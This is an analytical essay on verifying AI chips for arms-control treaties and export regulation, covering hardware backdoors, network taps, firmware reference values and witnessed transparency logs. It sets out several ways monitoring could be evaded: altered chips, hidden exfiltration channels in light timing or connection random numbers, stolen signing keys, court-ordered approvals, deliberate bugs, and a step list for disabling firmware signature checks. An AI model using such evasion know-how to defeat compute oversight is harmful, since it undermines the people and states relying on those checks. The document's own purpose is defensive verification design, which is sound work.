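In a data centre with 100,000 chips, of which 100 are altered, examining 3,200 chips would give a 96% chance of finding an altered one. The examination destroys the chips, which at $30,000 each would cost $96 million. If only one chip were altered, a sample of the same size would have a 3.2% chance of including it. Harack and colleagues warn that one altered chip could be enough for an attacker in some systems, if it gave access to unencrypted data shared by a whole group of chips.

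Baker and colleagues are more optimistic about inspection. To save time, inspectors could take many copies of a chip, strip each one down to a different layer and scan them all at once. They could also limit the scan to a small security block. But even a perfect scan would show only how the manufacturer built the chip. The designer would still have to disclose the design, and engineers would have to compare it with the scan and search the design for backdoors.

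Some alterations may not show up in images of the chip. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* cites backdoors made by changing the doping, the impurities that control how a transistor conducts electricity. These backdoors add no components and leave the layout unchanged, and Cankaya considers them nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope.

The problem remains even if the designer is honest, because most designers send their files to another company's factory. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) explains that the factory has to follow the design exactly, and that a backdoor in the silicon can lie dormant until a particular event triggers it. Software updates may be unable to fix or fully reveal such a backdoor. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) reviewed the available defences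 and found that none is enough on its own. They recommend combining several, with the strictest checks on the most critical chips, and appointing neutral third parties to do the checking.

### How far the objection goes

The sceptics show that a designer could forge reports, but they don't show that any has done so. A designer would also have to plan a hardware backdoor before manufacture, and if it put the backdoor in every chip, customers in friendly countries would receive it too. If someone found it, the designer could lose much of its business.

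Baker and colleagues think today's chips may be secure enough, but expect that without a major effort, the chips' security features will have permanent flaws that let operators bypass them. Gloria Z calls the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest problem with TEEs, but still sees a strong case for them because they already work with existing software and AI companies have commercial reasons to improve them.

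Harack and colleagues would use the chips' existing security features alongside separate devices, so that anyone cheating would have to defeat both. Cankaya, a MIRI researcher, goes furthest and wants the field to give very low priority to building AI chips that rival states can both trust.

### Watching the chips from outside

The alternative is to attach separate devices that don't depend on the chips' own reports. Baker and colleagues describe two main types. Network taps copy the data sent between machines, and analogue sensors measure things such as power use. If an operator declared a small job while the chips drew enough power for a much larger one, inspectors would have reason to investigate, whatever the firmware reported.

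These methods are less precise than a truthful report from the chip. Inspectors have to infer what the chips are doing, so an operator might hide a small share of its computing. The most revealing taps would sit between individual chips, but companies would have to redesign the proprietary connections there. Close monitoring might require a tap or sensor for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of devices.

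Outside devices could still be ready sooner than new security features in AI chips, which take years to design, make and distribute. Harack and colleagues estimate that states might develop and deploy the devices after as little as several months of focused work. They don't need the most advanced manufacturing, so an older factory could make them while representatives of both states watched.

### Why mutually trusted chips may be unnecessary

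Two rival states would struggle to agree that any chip, however simple, was safe. Cankaya's proposal, a working draft, avoids the need for agreement by having each state trust only its own devices and check what the other state's devices send out.

1. An optical splitter copies the traffic on each cable that connects a group of AI servers to the outside. It is made of fused glass fibres and contains no electronics, so both states can inspect it.
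2. The inspecting state's tap hashes the copied traffic and sends out only the hashes.
3. A second splitter gives the inspected state a copy of everything the tap sends. That state calculates the hashes from its own record of the traffic, to confirm that the tap isn't leaking secrets.
4. The inspected state keeps the original data.
5. Later, the inspecting state picks hashes at random. The other side has to supply the matching data to an isolated set of computers inside the data centre.
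6. Each state has its own computer there. Both check the data against the hashes, repeat the AI computation and decide whether the treaty allows it. A result leaves only if the two computers agree.

A rigged tap could send correct hashes but hide a message in the timing or wavelength of its light pulses. Its signal therefore passes through the inspected state's equipment, which converts it to electricity and back to light. That equipment might alter the hashes, so another splitter returns a copy of the converted signal to the tap for comparison.

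The AI servers could also hide messages in ordinary network traffic by encoding them in the random numbers that internet connections use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a gateway that replaces these random numbers with ones neither state controls. The states would generate the replacements with a coin-flip protocol. In a typical version, each side chooses a number and commits to it by sending its hash, then both reveal their numbers and combine them.

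Cankaya and colleagues apply the sampling formula to the stored hashes. If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of catching at least one false record. The odds are the same as for altered chips, but checking a record doesn't destroy anything.

The gateway would help against e90b. The encryption keys that e90b copies are useful to the designer only if they leave the building. If they left over a tapped cable, a challenge to that traffic could reveal data that the declared work didn't explain. The operator of a forbidden training run would face the same difficulty when trying to send out the finished model. But the gateway doesn't directly stop either program from running, and it wouldn't prevent a backdoor from disabling the chips during a crisis.

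### What the outside devices can miss

Nobody has built the gateway yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The larger system also needs guards, control over who enters the data centre, and sensors for suspicious radio or sound signals. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* warns that even if inspectors tapped every optical cable, an operator might smuggle data out another way. Taps also can't reveal a data centre inspectors don't know about.

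Baker and colleagues point out that if the inspecting state repeats the computations on a second chip of the same model, that chip could contain the same backdoor. The state could instead have the code converted to run on its own hardware. It could also imitate the original chip in software, but an expert the researchers interviewed estimated the overhead at around 10,000 times, which would limit this to very small tests.

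A failed check doesn't prove cheating either. Cankaya gives the example of a cosmic ray changing one bit of data. He argues that the two states need to test the system for such errors and agree in advance how to investigate a mismatch, because treating every fault as a violation would soon destroy the treaty.

### The outside devices have firmware too

Monitoring the chips from outside, instead of relying on their own reports, would still require reference values. Cankaya wants the taps to contain no software, but he would build them from field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits depend on a configuration file loaded after manufacture. Someone who altered that file could make a tap ignore part of the traffic. The computers that repeat the AI work also need ordinary software and would receive new checking programs as the treaty's rules changed.

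The inspecting state therefore has to know that its tap, inside a rival's building, still has the right configuration. It wrote the configuration file, so it can calculate the reference value itself. The rival doesn't have to trust that value, because it checks the tap's output.

The situation is different for the shared devices that Baker and colleagues propose. They recommend that both states use the same design, that it be as simple as possible and open source, and that each state scan the devices and take some apart. Both states would then need the same list of approved firmware. The states could rebuild each release from source and enter it in a log with witnesses from both. Google already does much of this for ArmoredWitness.

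All of this is easier for a small device than for an AI accelerator. Cankaya argues in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that a tap's circuits can be simple enough to inspect physically if a separate cluster does the complicated checks. Harack and colleagues note that inspectors can reliably photograph single-layer chips whose features are much larger than those on today's chips. The small device's designers also have fewer trade secrets to protect, because it doesn't have to compete on speed.

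Simplicity improves security but doesn't guarantee it. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that dedicated security devices also have a poor record. Cankaya reports that nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. He therefore has each state check the other's devices in his design, which still depends on each state keeping its own devices secure.

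### Pressured vendors and hostile vendors

The case against relying on the vendor's firmware is strongest when the verifier doesn't trust the vendor at all. But many customers believe the vendor designed the chip honestly, and worry only that somebody may later pressure the vendor into approving altered firmware.

| Setting | Position of the vendor | What better reference values can do | What else the verifier needs |
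|---|---|---|---|
| A bank renting GPUs from a cloud company | Trusted | Catch firmware changed by the cloud company's staff | Physical security at the data centre |
| A company using chips from a country that might pressure the vendor | Honest at first, but open to pressure | Expose firmware approved for only a few machines | A check on new chip certificates |
| A US regulator monitoring exported NVIDIA chips | Trusted, but the chips' owner may not be | Catch firmware that NVIDIA didn't approve | Protection against key theft by the owner |
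| A state inspecting a rival that uses its own country's chips | Possibly the adversary | Catch changes made without the designer's help | Outside devices, guards and inspections |

In the second setting, the vendor can still issue new firmware, manifests and certificates. All three can go in a public log, as the certificates of Meta's AMD processors already do. If verifiers rejected unlogged certificates, a vendor that issued a certificate for a nonexistent chip would have to leave a public record of it.

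In the last setting, the designer could have prepared the forgery before the first chip left the factory. Logging the designer's firmware would still prevent some simpler forms of cheating, but the inspecting state would need evidence from devices the designer didn't make. The same company could also move from one setting to another. Its older chips might have been designed before anyone considered a treaty, but its government would have a clear reason to ask for a backdoor in any chip designed after negotiations began.

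## Whether a secretly ordered or complicit approval would be caught

Supporters of vendor signatures, rebuilding, logging and sealed builds disagree first about whether anyone would notice if a vendor under pressure, or someone who had stolen its keys, approved altered firmware.

To compare them, suppose that a verifier enforces one of four rules and rejects every machine that breaks it.

- With vendor signatures alone, it accepts any measurement in a signed manifest.
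- With rebuilding, it accepts only measurements that somebody it trusts has reproduced from public source.
- With logging, it accepts only firmware whose hash and file are in a public log with enough independent witnesses.
- With logging and sealed builds, the source can stay secret. The log must also contain an attestable-build certificate and a statement from a reviewer who has read the source code that the certificate names.

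### Who would notice, and when

In a general release, every customer gets the altered file. If the vendor only has to sign it, the first person to notice will be a researcher who happens to analyze that release, perhaps years later. A log doesn't speed up detection much, because the researcher could already get the file. Under the rebuilding rule, the vendor has to publish the harmful code as source and disguise it as a mistake or a feature. With a sealed build, the vendor has to get the code past a reviewer before any verifier will accept the firmware.

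If a vendor only has to sign its firmware, it can make a targeted release without publishing anything, and probably nobody will notice. Rebuilding the firmware from source stops the release if everyone has the same source, but the vendor could give the victim a separate copy of the source containing the change. With a log, the vendor has to publish e90b, the build that copies encryption keys, before Machine B can pass attestation. A monitor that reads the log daily will see the entry within a day, but may need weeks to work out what the file does. A sealed build also forces the vendor to show a reviewer the altered source.

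A thief who holds the signing keys for both firmware and manifests can pass a check that covers only signatures, and the vendor can't see what the thief has signed. Under the other rules, the firmware fails the first check unless the thief publishes matching source, adds a log entry or deceives a reviewer. The vendor would recognise a log entry it hadn't made. But a government that has seized the key by court order can forbid the vendor to disclose the entry, and outsiders then have to find the problem themselves.

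None of the four rules catches an operator who installs an old, flawed version. The old version's signature, source, log entry and build certificate are all genuine, and installing it involves no public step. The rules also don't catch false reports, in which the chip reports the hash of firmware that deserved approval instead of the firmware it is running.

| Case | Vendor signatures alone | Rebuilding | Logging | Logging with sealed builds |
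|---|---|---|---|---|
| General release | Missed unless somebody takes the file apart | Readers can find the change, because it is in the public source | Little better than signatures, because customers already had the file | The reviewer can find the change before release |
| Targeted release | Missed, because only the victim gets the file | Caught if everyone has the same source | Entry visible within days, but somebody has to find the harmful code | Entry visible, and the reviewer sees the second source |
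| Stolen keys | Missed until a sample turns up, because both signatures are valid | Rejected, because no public source matches | Rejected, or visible to the vendor if the thief logs it | Rejected, because no reviewer has approved the source |
| Old flawed version | Missed until somebody withdraws it | Missed, because it rebuilds exactly | Missed, because its entry stays valid | Missed, because its certificate stays valid |
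| False report | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

### Stolen and leaked keys

Stuxnet shows how long a stolen signing identity can go unnoticed. This malware reprogrammed industrial controllers, probably to sabotage a site in Iran. The attackers signed its driver in the name of Realtek, a large hardware maker, so that Windows would load it without raising suspicion. Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011) dates that signature to January 25, 2010. The security company VirusBlokAda reported the malware 143 days later, on June 17. Verisign revoked Realtek's certificate on July 16. The next day, another security company found a new driver signed in the name of JMicron, a second hardware maker.

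Realtek itself does not appear to have noticed the misuse. If Windows had rejected drivers without a public log entry, the attackers would have had to log theirs, and Realtek could have spotted a driver it had never made. Stuxnet spread far beyond the five organisations it was aimed at, and had reached about 100,000 computers by late September. Spreading like this gives security companies many chances to find malware, but firmware sent to one data centre wouldn't spread.

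Securelist's *Stuxnet signed certificates frequently asked questions* explains that the signed driver still loaded without any warning after the certificates were revoked, and that revocation only prevented the attackers from signing more malware. In another post, Securelist called revoking the certificate of such a large company unfeasible, because it would make an enormous amount of legitimate software unusable. A chip vendor that revoked its main firmware key could face the same problem. It is easier for a verifier to reject the hash of the malicious file.

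Cryptographic key leaks are common in the firmware of ordinary computers. *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) counts the products affected by three of these leaks.

| Leak | Keys | Products affected |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub repository of Intel-platform firmware, 2022 | 5 Boot Guard keys and 1 sensor-hub key | 47 from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel |
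| MSI, 2023 | 4 Boot Guard keys | 116 MSI devices |
| MSI, 2023 | 27 firmware-signing keys | 57 MSI products |
| MSI, 2023 | 1 Intel manufacturer's key | 14 devices from several companies |
| Clevo, 2025 | 2 Boot Guard keys | 15 firmware images for Gigabyte devices |

Intel's Boot Guard checks a computer's firmware before it runs. The computer's manufacturer burns a hash of the approved key into the hardware and can't change it afterwards, so a computer that relies on a leaked key stays exposed permanently. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates responses to security flaws, reported that Clevo had removed the software containing its keys but had not announced a remedy.

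The public learned of all three leaks because the keys became public. A ransomware gang released MSI's files, and Clevo had shipped its own keys, unencrypted, in a firmware update package. An intelligence service that copied such keys would have kept the theft secret. Even then, a verifier that required a log entry would reject forged firmware that the computer itself accepted.

Sometimes an attacker doesn't have to steal a key. Some computers left the factory with a master key labelled "DO NOT TRUST", which a firmware supplier had meant only for testing. According to Matrosov and Pagani, the secret half of one such key was on GitHub for months in 2023, and 10% of the 80,000 firmware images they examined used test keys. They also say Google researchers could forge valid updates for AMD processors because AMD had used an example key printed in a US government standard.

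Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on December 5 that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in the US post-quantum standards. They did not name the affected methods. If a vendor signs its manifests with one of them, an attacker might eventually be able to forge an approval without the key. An attacker might also be able to forge the signatures on a log's checkpoints if the log uses an affected method.

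### A signed tool that could switch off the check

Signed firmware can be unsafe even if nobody intended harm. In *BombShell*, the security company Eclypsium examined small command-line programs, called UEFI shells, that the laptop maker Framework had signed so that Linux users could update their firmware. The shells run before the operating system and include a command, mm, that can write to any address in memory, which an attacker could exploit.

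1. The attacker starts the signed shell, which the computer trusts.
2. The attacker finds the place in memory that points to the signature-checking routine.
3. The attacker overwrites it with zeros, which turns off the check.
4. The computer then loads unsigned code, while still reporting that Secure Boot is on.

A startup script can repeat this every time the computer starts. Eclypsium estimated that roughly 200,000 laptops and desktops were affected. It also stressed that the shells were legitimate diagnostic tools, not planted backdoors.

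A log would have made little difference, because Framework already distributed the files. Someone needed to examine them. Examining them wasn't hard once someone had thought of it, and Eclypsium wrote a short script that searches a shell for signs of the command. An automated audit could run the same test on every release, but it would catch only dangers that its developers already knew about.

The repair also shows how an old version can remain approved. For three of the eight product lines that Eclypsium lists, Framework had released a safer shell but had not yet blocked the old one, so an attacker could supply a copy of the old shell and use that.

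Withdrawals can also fail to reach everyone. Computers use a shared list of blocked hashes, but Matrosov and Pagani found that the industry's version lacked some entries that Microsoft's had. For more than six months, products relying on the industry's list accepted software with a publicly known flaw. If vendors put withdrawals in the same log as approvals, anyone could compare the two lists.

### How public logs exposed Symantec

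Symantec ran one of the largest certificate authorities. On September 14, 2015, its Thawte brand issued a pre-certificate (the version an authority submits to a log) for google.com without Google's permission. Google found it in the Certificate Transparency logs and published the news four days later (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015, *Improved Digital Certificate Security*). Chrome had required log entries for this type of certificate since January of that year.

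Symantec said that its test certificates had never left its secure test systems and that it had destroyed the secret keys. It had submitted the google.com certificate to the logs only because it did so by default for certificates of that type, so logging exposed the certificate even though nobody at Symantec was trying to report it.

The logs also let outsiders check Symantec's explanation. Symantec admitted to issuing 23 test certificates without the knowledge of the domains' owners. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google found several more in the logs with "a few minutes of work". Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* dates the practice from April 2009 to September 2015. Later, the researcher Andrew Ayer used the logs to find another 108 improper certificates, according to TechTarget's *Certificate Transparency snags Symantec CA for improper certs*.

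This is good evidence for logging, because chip customers have to worry about a supplier that misjudges or minimises its own misconduct. However, Google was an unusually capable victim. It knew which certificates it had requested, employed people to read the logs and could punish Symantec through its own browser. *SoK* (2023), a survey of transparency logs, notes that only browser makers can act on such a discovery by blocking the authority.

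### Log entries that nobody read

Most domain owners hire a monitor instead of reading the logs themselves, and monitors are less reliable than the logs. *Certificate Transparency Revisited* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments with 6,000 randomly chosen domains in which no monitor returned complete results for every domain. Between 12.6% and 52.3% of the relevant certificates were missing. Sun and colleagues also tested six monitors themselves and found 14 potential design or implementation faults. One monitor treated capital and small letters as different, so an attacker could have hidden a false certificate by writing the address as "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm".

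Even a company that runs a monitor can miss certificates for its own addresses. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service, without Cloudflare's permission. All of them were in public logs, but Cloudflare, which operates logs and sells alerts to its customers, learned of them only from outsiders in September 2025. In *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), the company says it missed them because its system did not send alerts for IP addresses, its filters were too weak to pick out the alerts that mattered, and it had not turned on alerts for all its domains. Staff also misjudged the first two reports they received.

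Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had used the certificates in an attack. It called the detection lucky, because most programs that use this service don't require certificates to be logged, and Fina could have left these out of the logs.

Frequent harmless alerts contribute to such failures. Cloudflare's *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available* quotes a customer who received so many alerts about routine renewals that they stopped reading them and then turned them off. Cloudflare now filters out alerts about certificates it issued itself.

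| Misuse | Began | Became known | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realtek's signature on Stuxnet | January 25, 2010 | June 17, 2010, after 143 days | A security company |
| Symantec's certificate for google.com | September 14, 2015 | By September 18, 2015, within 4 days | The domain's owner, from the logs |
| Fina's certificates for 1.1.1.1 | February 18, 2024 | September 1, 2025, after 561 days | Outsiders, thanks to the logs |

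These are only three incidents, but the two logged ones differ more from each other in time to discovery than either does from Stuxnet. That time depended on whether a competent person was reading the log.

A firmware log would be far smaller than the certificate logs, which were receiving about 15 million records a day in 2022, so it would be much easier to read in full. But spotting a bad entry would be harder, because only the vendor knows which releases it intended.

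Customers could pay a laboratory to examine each release, but they would need to know whether the laboratory was doing its job. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) deals with a similar situation, in which a domain owner discovers that somebody has used a false certificate and that the monitor it hired gave no warning. The paper proposes using signed receipts to establish whether the monitor failed. Owners could also test a monitor at random or have several monitors check each other. A firmware customer could similarly test the laboratory by giving it a file with a harmless planted flaw.

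### When a court orders the approval

On February 16, 2016, the FBI demanded that Apple write a special version of its iPhone operating system so the FBI could get into a phone used by one of the attackers in the San Bernardino shooting. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a law from 1789. It needed Apple's help because the phone accepted only software that Apple had signed. Apple fought the demand.

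The public knew about the dispute only because the FBI allowed Apple to disclose the order. In Freedom to Tinker's *Apple, FBI, and Software Transparency* (2016), computer scientist Bryan Ford worried about orders that stay secret. The US government had already demanded the master keys of Lavabit, Edward Snowden's email provider. If a company kept its signing key in hardware that prevents copying, a court could instead order the company to sign the altered software and say nothing about it.

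A government might secretly order Apple to sign an altered version 11.2.1. Ford proposed that devices accept software only if both the maker and a group of independent witnesses have signed it. The witnesses could include civil-liberties groups, large customers and foreign governments.

1. The phone will not accept the altered software without the witnesses' signatures, so Apple has to send it to them.
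2. The witnesses can't tell that it contains a backdoor, but they see two different files labelled 11.2.1.
3. Security researchers compare the files and look for the reason.
4. If Apple instead calls the altered version 11.2.1.1, the witnesses see a signed release that hardly any customers receive, which also attracts attention.

Ford did not think an ordinary log would be enough. At the time, coercing one certificate authority and two log operators was enough to get a false certificate past Chrome's strictest logging rule, and many of these authorities and operators were in the United States. The log operators could sign an entry and never publish it. Devices might discover the deception later by comparing records, but the FBI had the phone and could keep it offline. With Ford's method, the update itself would contain all the proof the phone needed. The same reasoning applies to a data centre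 whose internet connection the host state controls.

The argument is persuasive about secrecy but less so about preventing harm. The FBI wanted to open only one phone, once, so even if the altered software had appeared in a public log in the morning, the FBI could still have had the data by the evening. A verifier could reduce this risk by refusing firmware until its log entry was, for example, a week old, with a faster procedure for urgent fixes.

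Logging does not make it infeasible to distribute software covertly if the device will run that software without checking the log, as a Pixel phone will with its operating system. *Binaries Under Doormats*, an essay by davek, who worked on Google's expansion of Android logging, therefore goes too far in concluding that full logging makes covert distribution "infeasible". The essay includes a secret court order for a backdoored update among the threats that logging addresses. Google likewise promises that nobody, including Google, can change its authorised software without creating a public record, and that any "one-off" version will be detectable.

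davek also calls it "security theater" to log a cloud service's software but not the app that connects to it, because an altered app could send the user's data somewhere else. For AI chips, the equivalent of the app is the verifier. If the vendor supplies the verification software, a court could leave the firmware log alone and order an update that makes the verifier skip the log check. A customer who fears such an order should therefore build the verifier from source or require log entries for it too.

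The log's contents matter just as much. *Attestation in the age of AI* (Trusted Computing Group, May 2026) considers a state that compels a cloud provider to deploy compromised software, and concludes that opaque hashes give no meaningful assurance in that case. A hash becomes useful only when customers can connect it to an audit or a published file. The group itself wrote the model for NVIDIA's GPU manifests, which consist mainly of opaque hashes. The paper adds that a log stops an operator from hiding a malicious release but doesn't guarantee that anyone has inspected the release.

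### How a state could get round the log

A state that can order a signature can also order a log entry, but the entry would make e90b public, which is what supporters of logging want. To keep e90b secret, the state would have to make the log's operator create a second version of the log and get enough witnesses to countersign it. In the earlier example, where seven of nine witnesses must countersign, the state would need to control five. It might manage that if five of the witnesses were companies in its own country, so no single state should have power over that many.

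The vendor could also describe the altered firmware as a routine fix. Suppose it publishes 400 releases a year, 30 of them for a single customer. An honest vendor might well publish such a mix, so the log entry for e90b wouldn't look suspicious on its own. But a laboratory would have only those 30 files to compare with the ordinary releases. If it found the key-copying code, the description in the log would be evidence that the vendor had lied.

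Customers might not want to examine releases closely. The Trusted Computing Group points out that large AI systems need almost every component to work, and that a single false alarm can take hardware worth millions out of service. An operator whose machines were idle because of one unexplained release would be tempted to accept the vendor's description of it without investigating further.

The state could avoid an unusual log entry by having the vendor put the harmful code in the general release and activate it only on chips with certain serial numbers. Every machine would then report the same hash. But every customer would also have a copy of the release, and any of them could find the harmful code in it years later.

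A gag order can silence the vendor's staff, including an engineer who recognises a false log entry, but not researchers in other countries who can inspect the firmware. If the firmware is encrypted or the log contains only a hash, everyone who understands the release may work for the vendor or its contractors. Sealed builds have a similar weakness, since a court could order the reviewer to approve the source and keep quiet. Requiring reviewers from two rival countries would help, but the vendor would have to show its secrets to both.

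A deliberate bug is the best way to get around all four rules. The vendor publishes the source, builds the firmware from it, logs the result and gets it past a reviewer, who mistakes the flaw for an ordinary error or doesn't see it. If somebody finds the flaw later, the vendor apologises and issues a fix. Ford admits that his witnesses couldn't prevent this, and that even flaws in public source can be very hard to spot.

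A bug also carries risks for the state that orders it. Ford cites a US standard for generating random numbers, in which the National Security Agency apparently hid a backdoor. Unknown attackers later took over a copy of it in Juniper's network equipment by replacing the agency's secret value with their own. A bug in an AI chip would also expose the state's own data centres unless the state warned their operators, and every warning would make the secret harder to keep. AI tools that search firmware for flaws also shorten the time such a bug is likely to go undetected.

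A log therefore removes the easiest form of compulsion, in which a state orders a signed file that only the victim receives. The state could still compel an approval, but it would have to choose between an unusual entry in the public log and a flaw in the firmware that everyone receives. If the log kept the firmware file, investigators would have a permanent copy in either case.

### China's questions about the H20

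On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator publicly summoned NVIDIA over this kind of suspicion about the H20, an AI chip that the company sold in China. The regulator was concerned that the chips could be tracked and turned off remotely, and asked about "backdoor safety risks" (Fortune, 2025). Xinhua's *China's cyberspace body summons Nvidia for H20 chip security risks* (2025) adds that the regulator wanted proof as well as an explanation. Under Chinese law, a summons isn't normally a penalty, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*.

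That evening, an NVIDIA spokesperson told a Chinese newspaper that the company's chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely. NVIDIA repeated the denial in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, in which it argues that a built-in kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It cites the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. NVIDIA also recommends independent validation of products, but the post includes no results from such validation and no firmware files or hashes for the H20.

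NVIDIA's argument that backdoors are bad for business is reasonable, but a company under a secret order would publish the same denial. Outsiders had no evidence of a backdoor and no good way to rule one out.

NVIDIA could have narrowed the dispute considerably by keeping a witnessed log of its firmware, with readable files. Chinese laboratories could then have checked that H20s in China reported only logged releases, and searched those releases for code that tracked a chip or shut it down. They still could not have ruled out a backdoor in the H20's circuits or read-only code. If the Chip Security Act becomes law and NVIDIA adds location tracking through an update, such a log would show which release introduced it.

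## Who could run a shared log for AI chips, and who would accept it

A log exposes a secret approval only if vendors submit every release to it and verifiers reject any release that isn't in it. No such log exists for AI accelerators. The positions also differ on who could run one and what would persuade vendors, customers and rival governments to accept its rules.

### Hurst's five missing pieces

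In *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server*, Hurst lists five pieces of infrastructure that servers lack and argues that none of them is technically new. All five require companies to coordinate, which Hurst considers the hard part. The table applies the list to AI chips.

| Missing piece | Position for AI chips | Technical work left | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed measurements from firmware vendors for every release | NVIDIA publishes them, but AMD and Chinese makers apparently don't | Little, because the formats exist | Each vendor |
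| Signed measurements from operating-system suppliers | Would help to check the host computer, which runs the GPU's kernel driver | Little | Companies such as Red Hat, Canonical and SUSE |
| A transparency log for measurements | None | Little, because other industries already use the software | Vendors, verifiers and witnesses |
| A library that translates each vendor's records into a common form | Every vendor has its own format | The most, because someone has to write and maintain a translator for each vendor | Vendors, which would have to document their formats |
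| A simple verification service that isn't tied to one vendor | NVIDIA runs a service for its own chips | Moderate | An operator that customers trust |

Hurst expects signed measurements from firmware vendors to make the biggest difference, because thousands of organisations could stop compiling their own lists. NVIDIA's customers already have signed measurements, so they would gain more from a log. A log is of little use for AMD's and Huawei's accelerators until the companies publish some reference values.

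Hurst is encouraged by the web, where Certificate Transparency, common rules for certificate authorities and a shared database of trusted authorities all seemed unlikely until they existed. But browser makers could enforce those changes because they wrote the software that checks certificates, whereas NVIDIA itself supplies much of the software that checks attestations from its GPUs. Customers who want to enforce a log therefore need a verifier from somebody else, so the independent service is especially important for AI chips, even though it comes last in the list.

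### One release, from the vendor to the regulator

Suppose a regulator checks accelerators in a foreign data centre. The vendor currently ships firmware version 5.1, with the hash 7c41, and is about to release version 5.2, with the hash 93af. The log has nine witnesses, and the regulator requires countersignatures from seven of them and a wait of seven days.

1. On day 0, the vendor sends the log's operator the firmware file and a signed manifest. It can use its existing manifest format or CoRIM.
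2. The operator checks the signature and confirms that the log contains no other manifest for the same chip and version. It adds the manifest as entry 2,001, issues a new checkpoint and returns an inclusion proof of at most 11 hashes, or 352 bytes.
3. The witnesses check that the checkpoint extends the last one they signed. At least seven countersign it and add the time.
4. During the next seven days, monitors download the file and laboratories compare it with version 5.1. Anyone who finds a problem can warn the regulator.
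5. On day 7, the data centre installs the update, which comes with the manifest, the inclusion proof, the checkpoint and the countersignatures.
6. The regulator's verifier sends the chip a nonce and receives a report containing 93af. After the usual checks on the chip's certificate and signature, it checks the inclusion proof, the countersignatures and their times. It also searches its own copy of the log for a notice withdrawing the release.

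The verifier relies on the witnesses' times because the vendor and the operator could backdate the entry. Corrupt witnesses could also write false times. But if the verifier requires all seven countersignatures to be at least seven days old, and no more than four witnesses are corrupt, then at least three honest witnesses signed a checkpoint covering the entry a week or more before the check.

The witnesses don't read entries, so their signatures don't prove that monitors received the file. An operator could get the witnesses to countersign a checkpoint and then withhold the latest entry. Monitors would notice that the checkpoint covered an entry they couldn't download, and they would have a week to report it before the verifier accepted the release.

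The regulator's policy changes in several ways.

| Question | Policy based on the vendor's signature | Policy based on the log |
|---|---|---|
| Which values pass? | Any value in a manifest the vendor has signed | Only values in a logged manifest with seven countersignatures |
| When does a new release pass? | Immediately | After seven days |
| Can one version have two manifests? | Yes, if the vendor signs both | No |
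| Does a build for another country pass? | Yes | No |
| When does an old version stop passing? | When the vendor revokes a certificate or the verifier sets a minimum version | On the date in the withdrawal notice |
| Who supplies the verification software? | Often the vendor | The regulator, which compiles its own copy |

The regulator also has to decide what happens to a machine that fails attestation. The Trusted Computing Group points out that attestation has no effect on security if the verifier only records results where nobody checks them. A bank's verifier can withhold the bank's data from that machine, while an export regulator might send an inspector or refuse the owner's next licence.

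The vendor can keep its source code secret under this design, but it has to reveal more than NVIDIA does now. NVIDIA already publishes version numbers and expected hashes. It would also have to supply every firmware file, including the VBIOS, state which customers or countries each build is for, and announce when a version is no longer safe. If it refused to publish a file, the regulator could accept a signed statement from independent reviewers, such as an OCP SAFE report, but other laboratories could not then examine the file themselves.

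### Choosing an operator

The log itself would be cheap, but reviewing the firmware would cost far more than storing it. If vendors released 400 firmware packages a year, each as large as the 38-megabyte package for AMD's MI300X, the files would take up about 15 gigabytes.

If the witnesses are honest, the log's operator can't quietly alter an entry. It can still refuse or delay a submission or shut the log down, and a company running the log might be tempted to use these powers against a competitor. Hurst doesn't name an operator, and the candidates would appeal to different parties.

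| Possible operator | Who might accept it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Customers who already use its manifests | Rival vendors would depend on it |
| A group of cloud companies | Their customers, and vendors that sell to them | Some of the largest design their own AI chips |
| An industry body | Vendors and cloud companies | It can't compel a vendor to take part |
| The US Commerce Department | American regulators | China would probably refuse |
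| An international agency | States that sign a treaty | It doesn't exist |

Using two or three logs would give each operator less power. If one operator refused a vendor's submission, the vendor could go to another, and verifiers could accept proofs from either log. Monitors would have to read all the logs to check that no vendor had submitted different manifests for the same version.

For a treaty, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recommends the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) standard for nuclear material, under which tampering must leave evidence but need not be impossible. A witnessed log fits that standard well. According to the survey, on-chip meters that count a chip's calculations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, and by then the few countries that now dominate advanced chip-making may no longer do so. A log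 avoids this delay because it works with accelerators already in use, as long as they support attestation and their vendors publish the reference values.

### Nine witnesses and a bloc of four

Rival states could share a log without trusting its operator if they trusted enough of the witnesses. But a rule that prevents split views can also give a group of states a veto. Suppose verifiers require countersignatures from *k* of *n* witnesses. Let *s* be the number of corrupt witnesses needed to create a split view, and *v* the number needed to stall the log by refusing to sign.

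*s* = 2*k* − *n*

*v* = *n* − *k* + 1

Adding the first equation to twice the second removes *k*:

*s* + 2*v* = *n* + 2

For a fixed number of witnesses, then, making split views harder always makes stalling easier.

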